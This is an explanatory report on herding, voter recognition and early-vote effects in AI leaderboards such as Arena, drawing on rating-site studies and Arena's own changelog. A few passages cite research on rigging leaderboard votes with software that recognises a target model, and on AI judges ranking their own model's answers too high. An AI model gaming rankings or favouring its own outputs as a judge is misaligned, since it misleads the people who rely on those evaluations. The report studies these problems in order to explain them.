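*When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey and West, 2018) compared ratings of the same beers on two sites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer. Both sites show a beer's current average and latest ratings to anyone about to rate it. Sometimes a beer's first rating is very high on one site and very low on the other. If chance determines which site gets the high rating, any later difference between the sites should come from the first rating.

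The researchers matched 45,640 beers across the two sites. They measured each rating against the mean and standard deviation for its site and year, because BeerAdvocate users give higher marks and average ratings change over time. They called a first rating high if it was in the top 15% of first ratings on its site and low if it was in the bottom 15%. Of the 12,890 beers with at least five ratings on each site, 254 had a high first rating on one and a low first rating on the other.

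The second rating of these beers was about half a standard deviation higher on the site where the first had been high. The gap was about the same for the third, fourth and fifth ratings. Among beers with at least 20 ratings, the long-run average was still 0.28 standard deviations higher on that site. That average includes the first rating, which accounts for a little of the difference.

The comparison would be misleading if the two sites' users had different tastes. BeerAdvocate's users are mostly American, for example, and might rate a certain beer higher throughout without copying anyone. Lederrey and West checked for this by beer style and by country. For the most common styles and countries, each site was about equally likely to have the higher first rating. But the most extreme group had only 254 beers, so there were very few of each style. The check would also miss differences unrelated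 to style or country, such as one site's users getting fresher bottles.

In *The Fateful First Consumer Review*, Park, Shin and Xie (2021) used the same idea to study shopping sites. They collected the reviews of all 177 vacuum cleaner models that had at least one review on both Amazon and Best Buy in January 2015. More than 30% of the models had a positive first review on one site and a negative one on the other.

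In an interview for *Faculty research*, published by his university's Darla Moore School of Business, Park said that a year after a negative first review, a product's average rating was 0.29 stars lower than after a positive one. The product also had 15 fewer reviews after six months and 36 fewer after a year. The gap in average ratings shrank over time while the gap in the number of reviews grew, and both remained after three years. The researchers found the same pattern for toasters and digital cameras, and when they compared Amazon's American and Canadian sites.

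Park and colleagues explain this by lost sales rather than copying. In their model, a bad first review puts people off buying the product, so fewer people can review it and correct the first impression. Suppose a vacuum cleaner's buyers would give it 4.7 stars on average, but the first one gives it a single star. If all later reviewers ignore that review, the average will be 4.33 after ten reviews and 4.66 after a hundred. A product that sells slowly can stay near 4.33 for years, even though every review after the first was independent.

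Slow sales are an inference here, because the researchers could count reviews but not purchases. Glenski and Weninger describe two earlier studies that measured demand more directly. Alan Sorensen used books that the *New York Times* mistakenly left off its bestseller list to estimate how much a place on the list increases sales. Ward Hanson and Daniel Putler raised the download counters of randomly chosen software, and users became significantly more likely to download the programs with the largest increases. But both studies concern signs of popularity rather than the effect of one bad review.

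### Herding or different raters?

A rise in ratings after an early up-vote can come about without anyone changing their mind. In this invented example, 1,000 people view a comment:

| | Up-votes | Down-votes | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrary vote | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| More people vote, with the same opinions | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| The same number vote, but five switch sides | 85 | 35 | +50 |

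The score rises by the same amount in the last two rows, but voters change their opinions only in the last one. A third possibility is that the early vote attracts different voters, such as people who up-vote nearly everything.

Muchnik and colleagues could test whether early votes change people's opinions or only change who votes, because they repeatedly observed when each user voted up, voted down or did not vote. Their arbitrary votes increased the number of people voting. Taylor reports little evidence that these votes attracted different types of people, but the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of users, so a change of opinion accounts for at least part of the effect.

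Most rating sites offer no such experiment, and the people who rate a product in its first week often differ from those who rate it a year later. In Scientific American's *Manipulation of the Crowd*, Wharton School professor Eric Clemons gives the example of the science-fiction writer Larry Niven. Niven's fans buy a new novel at once and give it five stars. The high rating then attracts readers who don't usually like science fiction, and some of them give it one star.

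Suppose fans rate the novel 4.8 on average and other readers rate it 3.2. If fans write 90% of the early reviews, those reviews average 4.64. If fans write only 30% of the later reviews, those average 3.68. The average has fallen by almost a full star, although neither group has changed its opinion. The early ratings influenced who bought the book, but the later reviewers still judged it for themselves.

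The unusually high ratings on many shopping sites raise the same problem. Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jennifer Zhang asked 66 students to rate a music CD picked at random from Amazon. The students' ratings clustered in the middle of the scale, while the CD's Amazon reviews were mostly five stars. The researchers concluded that people who choose to buy a CD are already inclined to like it. But they told Aral that the students couldn't see earlier ratings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of choosing the CD from the effect of seeing other people's ratings.

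Average ratings can also drift because people come to use the scale differently. On both beer sites, the average rating rose from year to year and the spread of ratings narrowed. Lederrey and West suggest that users may have come to agree on what score an average beer should get, rather than imitating one another. Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters also became harder to please between 2023 and 2024, although each voted without seeing anyone else's verdict.

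A change in the pool of raters can change the amount of herding. *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings* (American Marketing Association, 2019) summarises research in which the strength of herding depended on the rater's experience. If a site attracts many newcomers, they may differ from established users in both their tastes and their readiness to follow others.

### What carries over to AI rankings

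These studies concern sites where raters can normally see an item's current score or its earlier reviews. A voter in a blind battle on Arena sees neither, and doesn't know which models wrote the answers. The 32% effect of one up-vote therefore can't be used to estimate how much one Arena vote affects the next.

Early losses on Arena also can't deter visitors from trying a model the way a bad first review deters buyers, because visitors don't choose which models they get. New voters will still see a model that lost its first few battles, as long as Arena keeps including it.

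The evidence applies more directly to download counts and public reviews of AI models, which people can see before they choose. Hanson and Putler's experiment is the closest parallel, since it involved software and a download counter. However, Columbia Business School's *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings* describes a mathematical model in which herding can leave a product's average rating well above or below its true value but usually doesn't change its rank among competitors. Herding could change the order more easily when competitors are nearly equal, as the leading AI models often are.

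Even with blind voting, a ranking can change because the mix of voters changes. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, while everyone else prefers A only 45% of the time. If programmers cast 20% of the votes, A wins 48% of its battles against B and is 14 points behind. If their share rises to 60%, A wins 54% and is 28 points ahead. On a chart of scores over time, A would seem to be gaining momentum, even though no voter had copied another and neither model had changed. Separating programmers' votes from everyone else's would reveal the cause, because A's win rate within each group would be unchanged.

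## Does hiding model names keep voters independent?

Visitors to Arena cannot see either model's name or score before they vote in a battle. The ranking can therefore influence a vote only if the voter knows or guesses which model wrote one of the answers and lets that model's reputation affect the choice.

Usually only one person votes on a given pair of answers, but Arena's video rankings used to be an exception. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its public record of changes to the rankings, explains that members of a community on the chat service Discord could once see each other's prompts and videos and vote on them. Several people could therefore vote on the same pair, and they might have discussed it there. In March 2026, after moving video voting to its own website, Arena announced that only the person who wrote the prompt could vote.

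### How voters might recognise a model

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. While collecting data on Arena, Singh and colleagues typed "Who are you?" into battles and used the replies to link 64 unreleased models to 10 developers. They could not identify another 14. Their questions did not distort the ranking, because Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity.

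In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters, including the one for leaked identities, more consistently to all votes. The rankings barely changed, which suggests that models naming themselves had not been a large problem, although Arena changed several filters at once.

A model's answers keep their style when its name is hidden. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

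Formatting explains only a small part of why models can be told apart by their answers. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy in identifying the model was 96.3% on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the researchers asked for one short paragraph and 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Shuffling the words in each answer made little difference, which suggests that much of the evidence must be in the words a model uses. Closely related models were harder to tell apart, with accuracy of 59.8% among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

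The strongest AI models can identify which lab's model wrote a text without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but their accuracy for the other eight labs was at most 35%. They usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, for Claude's.

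There is much less evidence about people. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 participants whether news texts came from a person or a language model, and the participants could not reliably tell. Telling two chatbots apart could be harder, because neither answer is human, or easier, because the voter sees both answers side by side.

An informal test suggests that people can tell some models apart without seeing their names. In August 2025, an X user called @flowersslop built a website where people could compare unlabelled answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. First AI Movers' *GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* (2025) reports that the creator told both models to give short answers without formatting because "otherwise it's too easy to see which one is which". Arena does not impose this restriction, so its voters have more clues about which model wrote each answer.

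Arena also gives voters practice at recognizing models, because it shows both names immediately after each vote. Someone who has voted in twenty battles has seen forty answers with the names attached. That is only a few per model, but many of the models come from the same labs. When Sun and colleagues gave their classifier only 10 training samples, it still identified the four smaller models 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

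Most visitors probably don't get enough practice to learn to recognise models, since the average user had had fewer than three conversations by January 2024. Frequent voters could learn much more, and they also account for a larger share of the votes. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do, for example by asking them to guess the models' names before the site reveals them.

Arena also hides the code names of unreleased models until after the vote. A code name revealed then can't affect that vote, but people can discuss it online and look for the model in later battles. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for instance, became widely known as "nano-banana". In September 2025, Arena noticed requests to generate images in its ranking of models that interpret images, and attributed them to the traffic nano-banana had brought. Visitors who hope to see a particular model may be quick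 to assume that an impressive answer came from it.

Someone who wants to cast false votes can train software to recognise a target model with more than 95% accuracy, as *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes. Honest voters have no reason to train such software, but they might still recognise a model's style.

### How much recognition could change a score

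Suppose two models are equally good, so each would normally win half of their battles. Now 5% of voters recognise model A and always vote for it. The other 95% still split evenly, so A's win rate is

0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 100% = 52.5%

The model's win rate rises by 2.5 percentage points, from 50% to 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(52.5 / 47.5), or about 17 points, on Arena's scale. More generally, if a share *r* of voters recognise the model and vote for it with probability *f*, while everyone else votes for it with probability *p*, its win rate changes by *r* × (*f* − *p*).

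| Voters who recognise A | How they vote | A's win rate | Change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All for A | 51.0% | +7 points |
| 5% | All for A | 52.5% | +17 points |
| 10% | All for A | 55.0% | +35 points |
| 5% | 60% for A, 40% against | 50.5% | +3 points |
| 5% | All against A | 47.5% | −17 points |

These percentages are illustrative, since the true share of voters who recognise a model is unknown. They do show that a small group could affect the top rankings, where models are often only a few points apart, if most of the group leaned the same way. If admirers and critics were equally common, their votes would cancel out.

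More votes would not solve the problem, because they would shrink the margin of error without correcting the lead itself. After 10,000 battles between two equal models, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a 17-point lead would look like a real difference in quality.

Voting for a recognised model is herding only if the voter favours it because of its rank or its reputation with other people. A programmer who recognises Claude and votes for it because it has worked well for them is relying on their own experience, though they may be judging this particular answer unfairly. Employees who vote for their company's model aren't herding either, nor are people who like a model's style without knowing whose it is. Any of these voters could produce the same 52.5% win rate, so it isn't enough to establish herding.

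If voters can recognise models, it matters whether they favour a model for its rank or out of loyalty to it, because a preference based on rank would move to whichever model was in first place. Suppose 5% of voters recognise the leader and always vote for it because it is in first place. If the leader is really 10 rating points worse than the second-placed model, it would win 48.6% of their battles on merit. With the extra support it wins 51.1%, which looks like an 8-point lead. Under these assumptions, a leader could be locked in at the top despite being up to 18 points worse than its rival. If the 5% were instead loyal to one model whatever its rank, that model would have an unfair advantage, but an early lead would bring it no additional votes.

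### Battles inside ordinary chats

In early 2026, Arena began inserting occasional battles into Direct mode, where visitors chat with a model they have chosen by name. Visitors return to their direct chat after voting, according to an Arena help page (2026). The two models in the battle are anonymous, but the visitor has just been talking to a model whose name they know.

Arena said in a notice on May 12, 2026 that its rankings would now count votes from battles in direct chat. Since March, it had turned 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. The prompts behind these votes are longer and harder on average, and more often involve coding. From these battles, Arena counts only votes that pick one answer over the other.

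It found that voters favoured Model A, the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. The notice does not give the size of either bias.

The left-hand bias has nothing to do with reputation, but the same-organisation advantage might. A visitor who chose to talk to Claude may recognise another Claude model in the battle and vote for it out of loyalty. There are at least two other possible explanations. People who choose Claude may like how Anthropic's models write, and would vote for that style even if they had never heard of the company. A model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model began. Arena's finding shows that the earlier chat affects the vote, but doesn't establish why.

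Whatever the cause, the advantage could let a lab's popularity in named chats raise its models' blind ranking. In an invented example, two labs have equally good models. Each model wins 50% of its battles against an equally strong opponent from a third lab, but 56% when its own lab's model wrote the earlier turns. Visitors choose the first lab for 40% of their direct chats and the second for 5%. The first lab's model would win 52.4% of these battles overall and the second lab's 50.3%, a difference of about 15 points on Arena's scale. The first model would rank higher only because more people had chosen its lab by name.

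### How Arena corrects the two biases

Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry calculation. In simplified form, with everything in points on Arena's scale, the calculation becomes

A's expected lead = (A's score − B's score) + L + S

*L* is the advantage of being on the left, and applies only to battles inserted into direct chats. *S* is the same-organisation advantage. It counts in A's favour if only A comes from the organisation whose model wrote the earlier turns, and against A if only B does. It has no effect if both or neither do. Arena fits *L* and *S* to the votes at the same time as the models' scores.

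Suppose models X and Y are equally good, but the answer on the left wins 54% of the time. They meet in 400 battles, and by chance X is on the left in 300. X wins 54% of those 300 and 46% of the other 100, which makes 208 wins, or 52%. A calculation without *L* would put X about 14 points ahead. A calculation with *L* compares the battles in which X was on the left with those in which it was on the right. It attributes 28 points to the left-hand side, whichever model is there, and gives X and Y the same score.

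The same comparison works for organisations. In the two-lab example, each model won 50% of its battles when another lab's model wrote the earlier turns and 56% when its own lab's model did. That difference is worth 42 points. The calculation assigns those points to *S*, and the two models come out equal. *S* is said to absorb the bias because the extra wins raise *S* instead of the models' scores.

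LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) had already used a similar method to adjust the ranking for the length and formatting of answers, which moved some models up or down. This adjustment removes the average benefit of long, heavily formatted answers, but voters still see the formatting and can use it to recognise a model.

A single term can correct only for an average effect. Suppose the same-organisation advantage is 60 points for one lab and 20 for another. If the term is 40 for both, the first lab will still have 20 points too many in the affected battles, and the second will have 20 too few. Arena could estimate a separate advantage for each lab, but each estimate would use fewer votes and be less certain.

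The advantage also may not be entirely a bias. If related models are better at continuing each other's conversations, some of the extra votes reflect quality, at least for people who use the same lab's models throughout. The term removes the effect of those votes on the score along with the effect of loyalty.

A more serious limitation is that Arena can correct only for what it records. It records which answer was on the left and who wrote the earlier turns, but not whether a voter recognised a model. Suppose a model's admirers recognise it equally often in all its battles, and their votes add 17 points to its lead over every opponent. A score that is 17 points too high would fit those votes exactly as well as an accurate score plus a 17-point reputation bonus. The calculation can't separate the bonus from quality without battles in which the bonus is absent.

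### Do names change how people rate answers?

Researchers could measure the effect of a name by showing people the same AI answer under its model's real name, a rival's name or no name, chosen at random. Several published experiments are similar, but none seems to have used both human raters and the names of competing AI models.

In a laboratory experiment by Jansen, Zhang and Schultz, participants rated the relevance of identical search results, shown in identical layouts under four search engine brands. The average ratings of the best-rated and worst-rated brands differed by 25%. The researchers estimated that a good brand raised perceived performance by about 15%.

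In most experiments with AI-written text, the labels tell people whether the author was a human or an AI. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) compared human texts with versions that ChatGPT, Claude or Llama had rephrased. Raters could not tell which was which, but the labels still changed their preferences. They preferred the human text more often when it was labelled "Human Generated" and less often when it was labelled "AI Generated".

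*The human-authorship halo* (2025) collected 2,780 responses from people judging how well passages matched a literary style. They saw no labels, true labels or false labels that presented AI passages as human work. With true labels, they chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time, significantly less often than with no labels. Some labels named GPT-4, but the comparison was with a human author, not another AI model. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) randomly concealed or disclosed the source of answers to popular questions. People favoured the AI's answers when the source was concealed, but not when it was disclosed.

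These results show that information about an author can affect people's judgements, but many people have strong feelings about human versus AI writing and may care less about the difference between two AI companies. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot that was introduced as either American ("DiscoveryAI") or Chinese ("ZhengheAI"). Both were really GPT-4o. Before the conversation, participants had less trust in the Chinese chatbot's character and intentions, though not in its abilities. It changed their opinions as much as the American one.

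This experiment measured persuasion, whereas Arena asks people which answer they prefer. The chatbots' names were also new to the participants, so neither had a reputation for quality. A famous name could have a larger effect.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) used the names of competing models, but its raters were also AI models. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged texts the three had written, which were labeled with true names, false names or no names. In one comparison, Claude's texts scored 60% under Claude's name and only about 18% under Gemini's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that real model names make such results hard to interpret, because an AI judge may be reacting either to a model's reputation or to seeing its own name.

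*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that eight AI judges ranked their own model's answers an average of 1.24 places too high, even without seeing any names. Revealing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. Hiding names could not prevent the bias because the judges favoured something in the answers themselves, as a person might favour a familiar style.

### Has anyone tested the effect of seeing the leaderboard?

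No researchers appear to have randomly shown the leaderboard to some Arena voters and not to others, then compared their blind votes, so the leaderboard's effect on those votes is unknown. It could be close to zero if few voters recognise the leading models.

Comparing Arena's Side by Side votes with blind votes on the same pairs of models would be informative but would not isolate the effect of showing the names. People who pick both models themselves may have different tastes from other voters and ask different questions.

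The closest experiment is in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), which was mainly about energy use. The researchers gave 365 people in the UK a choice between two chatbots, one rated five stars and one rated three, in a display based on current leaderboards, including Arena's. Both chatbots were the same model, GPT-4o mini. Among participants who saw only the performance ratings, 95.3% chose the five-star version.

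A second group also saw that the three-star chatbot used less energy, and 39.3% of them chose it. Those who did were less satisfied afterwards than participants who chose the five-star chatbot (median score 5.33 versus 6.00), and they rated the quality of the answers lower (median 5.00 versus 5.33).

The lower rating may have made people enjoy the same chatbot less. But participants chose their own version, so those who picked the three-star one may already have differed from the others. They also knew the rating of the chatbot they were using, as people do when they choose a model from a public ranking. Arena's voters don't see model names, so they would have to infer a model's rating from its answers.

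## How much do a model's first votes matter?

A model's early results can affect its score even if no voter knows how anyone else voted. The term "early-vote effect" can mean three different things. First, some rating methods produce a different score when the same votes arrive in a different order. Second, a small sample of votes can favour a model by luck. Third, people who vote in a model's first days may have different tastes, or ask different questions, from later voters.

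### Does the order of the votes matter?

The order mattered under Elo, which Arena used until it switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023. Elo updates a rating after every battle:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the model's predicted chance of winning, and K sets how far one battle can move the rating. In this example, K is 32, a new model starts at 1,000 points and its opponent stays at 1,000:

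| Order of results | After one battle | After two battles |
|---|---|---|
| Win, then loss | 1,016 | 999.3 |
| Loss, then win | 984 | 1,000.7 |

After winning, the model has a 52.3% chance of winning the next battle, so a loss lowers its score by 16.7 points, more than the 16 it had gained. The Bradley-Terry model gives both histories the same score, 1,000, because it counts one win and one loss in each, regardless of order.

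Elo gives recent votes more weight than early ones, so winning the latest battle leaves a model higher than winning an earlier one. Each new battle between roughly equal models removes about 4.6% of earlier battles' effect on the rating, so a battle's influence halves after about 15 more. With K at 4, the value in Arena's old notebook, halving takes about 120 battles. A model's first win would then add 2 points at first, but less than a hundredth of a point would remain after 1,000 further battles.

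A long streak can still matter, even with K at 4. If a model wins 100 battles against an opponent whose rating is fixed at 1,000 and then loses the next 100, it ends more than 60 points below 1,000, and if the losses come first, it ends equally far above. Real wins and losses are mixed together, so their order usually matters much less.

An Elo rating never settles, because the influence of old results keeps fading. With K at 4, even after a million battles between equal models, a rating would have a one-in-twenty chance of being more than 37 points from its true value. A Bradley-Terry score keeps getting more precise as votes accumulate, which helps explain why Arena's ratings became more stable when it switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry.

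The switch to Bradley-Terry also made early votes matter for longer. A vote from a model's first day now counts as much as an otherwise identical vote from yesterday. If the first voters were unusual, their influence on the score shrinks only as later votes outnumber theirs.

### How much can luck change a score?

The size of the luck in a score follows from the number of votes. The simplest case is a new model that meets opponents of about its own strength, whose scores are already known. After *n* battles, the standard error of its win rate is 0.5 / √n. With 1,000 battles that is 1.6 percentage points, so the usual 95% margin of error, 1.96 times as large, is 3.1 percentage points either way. Near even odds, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 6.9 points on Arena's scale, so the margin on the score is about 21.5 points. For any number of votes:

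margin of error ≈ 681 / √n

The last column of the next table shows how often luck would put the worse of two models ahead if both had the same number of votes and their true difference was 10 points.

| Votes per model | Margin of error | Chance that the worse model ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±68 | 42% |
| 1,000 | ±21.5 | 26% |
| 3,000 | ±12.4 | 13% |
| 10,000 | ±6.8 | 2% |

Halving a score's margin of error takes four times as many votes, so the first few thousand votes narrow it much more than the next few thousand do.

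The formula matches Arena's figures for new models. In November 2026, Arena listed Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 at 1387 ± 12 in its text-to-image ranking after 3,082 votes, and the formula gives ±12.3. For models with many votes, the formula gives margins that are too small. OpenAI's gpt-image-2 had a margin of ±4 after 110,696 votes, twice what the formula predicts.

The real margin is wider, partly because the opponents' scores are uncertain too. One-sided battles also provide less information than even ones, so a model that wins 80% of its battles has a margin about 25% wider. In July 2025, Arena began using an improved version of the weighting that corrects for how often models appear, and warned that this would widen the margins and produce more ties, especially in rankings with few votes.

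The formula also treats every vote as separate evidence, which is least realistic early on. A visitor who casts 50 votes supplies 5% of a model's first 1,000 votes but only 0.05% of its first 100,000, so one visitor's unusual taste matters far more at the start. Repeated prompts cause a similar problem, because a thousand votes on one question are weak evidence of how well a model answers others. Arena therefore limits how many votes it keeps on the most common prompts. The stronger filter it introduced in July 2025 removed about 10% of all submitted votes.

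### When does Arena publish a score?

Because of the 1,000-vote minimum, visitors never see a score based on a model's first ten or fifty votes. Arena typically waits beyond the minimum until the rating has stabilised.

Once Arena starts testing a public model, it does not let anyone pause or end the test, and it publishes the score when the test is complete. The developer therefore can't withdraw the model after an unlucky first few hundred votes and try again. Developers can withdraw unreleased models, so they can test several versions and keep the one with the luckiest votes.

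A score can still appear before it is precise enough to separate a model from its neighbours. Arena introduced the rank spread in November 2025 to show this uncertainty. The best and worst ranks come from the confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible values around the scores, which Arena compares as follows:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

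worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

The top of the text-to-image ranking that Arena (2026) published on June 3 shows how this works:

| Raw rank | Developer | Score | Interval | Rank spread | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | 1384 ± 6 | 1378 to 1390 | 1 | 44,141 |
| 2 | Reve | 1280 ± 11 | 1269 to 1291 | 2 to 3 | 3,455 |
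| 3 | Google | 1269 ± 4 | 1265 to 1273 | 2 to 3 | 74,709 |
| 4 | Microsoft | 1254 ± 7 | 1247 to 1261 | 4 to 5 | 10,132 |

Only OpenAI's interval lies entirely above Reve's, so Reve's best possible rank is second. Google's interval extends to 1273, above the lower end of Reve's at 1269, so Reve could also be third. Reve's model had just joined the ranking and was 11 points ahead of Google's, but with less than a twentieth as many votes.

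Two models can differ by a statistically significant amount even when their intervals overlap. If each score has a margin of ±4, the intervals overlap until the scores are 8 points apart, but a difference of about 6 points meets the usual 95% standard if the two errors are independent. The rank spread is therefore a conservative way to separate models, whereas the raw rank always puts a single model first, even when the top two are a fraction of a point apart.

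### How few votes decide first place?

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used historical data released by Arena, including 57,477 votes from the GPT-4 era, and found that removing two of those votes changed which model ranked first.

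Trying every combination would take too long, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from that many. Instead, the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation confirms that the leader changes. But the method can miss a fragile ranking because it does not test every combination.

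In the two decisive votes, second-place GPT-4-1106-preview lost to Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Removing those two votes moved it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

A surprising loss lowers a model's score more than an ordinary one, almost twice as much if the model had a 95% chance of winning rather than an even chance. Even so, for a model with 5,000 fairly even battles, removing one such surprising loss would raise the score by only about 0.13 points. Two votes can therefore change the leader only if the top two models are practically tied, and two votes chosen at random would almost never do it.

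The researchers also showed the two battles to a stronger AI model, GPT-5.1, which judged both votes to be unlike a typical user's preference. The voters may have been careless or had good reasons that GPT-5.1 could not detect.

Other rankings took more votes to overturn:

| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
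| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball result suggests that rankings can be this fragile wherever the best contestants are closely matched, not only in votes on AI. The MT-bench ranking was much harder to overturn, and Huang and colleagues think its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges may be the reason. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the researchers also found that rankings are less fragile when the gaps between scores are wider. The comparison therefore can't establish that expert votes are more reliable.

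Confidence intervals do not fully solve this problem. In some rankings, one model was the sole leader even after Huang and colleagues accounted for the intervals, but it lost that status when they removed a small share of the votes. An interval shows how much a score could vary with another random sample of votes, whereas this test removes the votes that most affect the ranking.

The test shows that a headline about a new leader can depend on whether two particular visitors happened to vote. The result doesn't depend on when people voted, so the two decisive votes could have come from the first week or the last.

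### What if the first voters are different?

A margin of error accounts for luck but not for a change in who is voting. In an invented example, the first 2,000 voters choose a new model 60% of the time against opponents of equal strength, and everyone who votes later chooses it 50% of the time. If later voters are the group that matters, the model's score is too high by the following amounts:

| Total votes | Overall win rate | Score too high by | Margin of error |
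|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60% | 70 points | ±15 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 14 points | ±7 |
| 20,000 | 51% | 7 points | ±5 |
| 50,000 | 50.4% | 3 points | ±3 |

After 2,000 votes, the published margin of error would be 15 points, but the score would be off by 70. Later votes correct the score only by outnumbering the early ones.

Something like this may have happened to gpt-image-2. On April 21, 2026, Arena (2026) announced on X that the model had entered the text-to-image ranking in first place with a score of 1512, 242 points ahead of the next model. A model with that lead would be expected to win about 80% of its battles against the runner-up.

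On May 5, Arena revised the score, saying that the new one "reflects performance across Arena's full user base". This implies that the first score came from only some of Arena's users. Arena did not say who they were or give the size of the revision in its notice. By June 3 the score was 1384, 128 points lower than at the start. Votes cast after the revision may account for some of that fall.

Luck doesn't plausibly explain the drop. Even with only 1,000 votes, the fewest Arena allows, the first score of a model winning 80% of its battles would have had a margin of error of about 27 points. A general fall in scores can't explain the drop either. The runner-up had 1270 points in April, and Google's best model still had 1269 in June. Against an opponent at that level, gpt-image-2's predicted win rate fell from 80% to 66%.

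The first voters may have liked the model's images more than other people did, or asked for the kinds of image it was best at. They could also have recognised the new model and been eager to see it win. Arena suggests that groups of users differed but doesn't specify which difference mattered.

After the revision, gpt-image-2 was still in first place, 104 points ahead of Reve's model, so the early votes had exaggerated its lead but hadn't changed which model ranked first. But the larger figure had already spread. On April 29, *A New Top Banana* (2026), an article on a Duke University website, described the gap of more than 240 points as the largest in the leaderboard's history and attributed it to the model's ability to plan images before drawing them.

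Arena already had a label for scores that might change in this way. Since September 2025, it has marked a score as "preliminary" if it collected the votes while the model was anonymous and unreleased. The label stays until enough people have voted on the model after its public release. It doesn't indicate in which direction or how far the score might move.

### When the model changes

Two months later, on July 12, 2026, Arena revised the early scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, this time by discarding votes cast before July 1. The change applied to the model's scores in the code, vision, document and search rankings. Arena gave no reason in its notice.

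The likely explanation is that the model itself had changed. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released the model on June 9 and suspended access three days later because of US export controls. When it returned on July 1, it had a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects requests that might help with cyberattacks, blocks them, and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

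If Arena's visitors received the same service, the June and July votes were about somewhat different products. In an invented example, Fable 5's own answers win 65% of battles against a certain group of opponents, and Opus 4.8's win 50%. If the classifier sends one request in ten to Opus 4.8, the overall win rate falls to 63.5% and the score drops by 11 points. A score that pooled votes from before and after the change would not accurately describe either version.

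Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded Fable 5's early scores on June 11 as 1665 for code (98 points ahead of the previous leader), 1495 for documents and 1307 for vision. Arena did not say in its notice how much the July recalculation changed these scores.

In August, Arena changed the scores of two versions of an image model, Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, because the original scores were based on images from another company's hosting service. The revised scores reflect the models' native service. Here too, the question was whether early voters had judged the right product, and the scores could change without voters changing their minds.

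Arena also sometimes adds old votes. When it began counting battles from direct chats in May 2026, it said it would gradually include those collected since March and that scores might shift slightly as a result. A model's score for a given month can therefore depend on when someone calculates it.

### Do first scores usually drift?

The drop in gpt-image-2's score was unusually large compared with other changes in the same ranking. Reve 2.0 and the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6, which Arena (2026) lists as Sunburst and Flare, moved much less:

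| Model | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 1512 at its debut | 1384 ± 6 after 44,141 votes |
| Reve 2.0 | 1280 ± 11 after 3,455 votes | 1268 ± 6 after 15,282 votes |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst | 1406 ± 13 after 2,697 votes | 1410 ± 9 after 6,547 votes |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Flare | 1384 ± 13 after 2,532 votes | 1375 ± 9 after 6,447 votes |

The earlier figures for GPT-Image-2.6 come from a slightly older version of Arena's ranking. The changes in the last three rows could easily be due to chance. gpt-image-2 was also stable after its drop, with a score of 1382 in November.

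Established models' scores also change a little. In February 2026, OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) listed GPT Image 1.5 at 1248 on Arena's scale, and by June its score was 1242. Small changes like this can come from new opponents or changes to Arena's filters, so they don't mean that a model's first voters were wrong.

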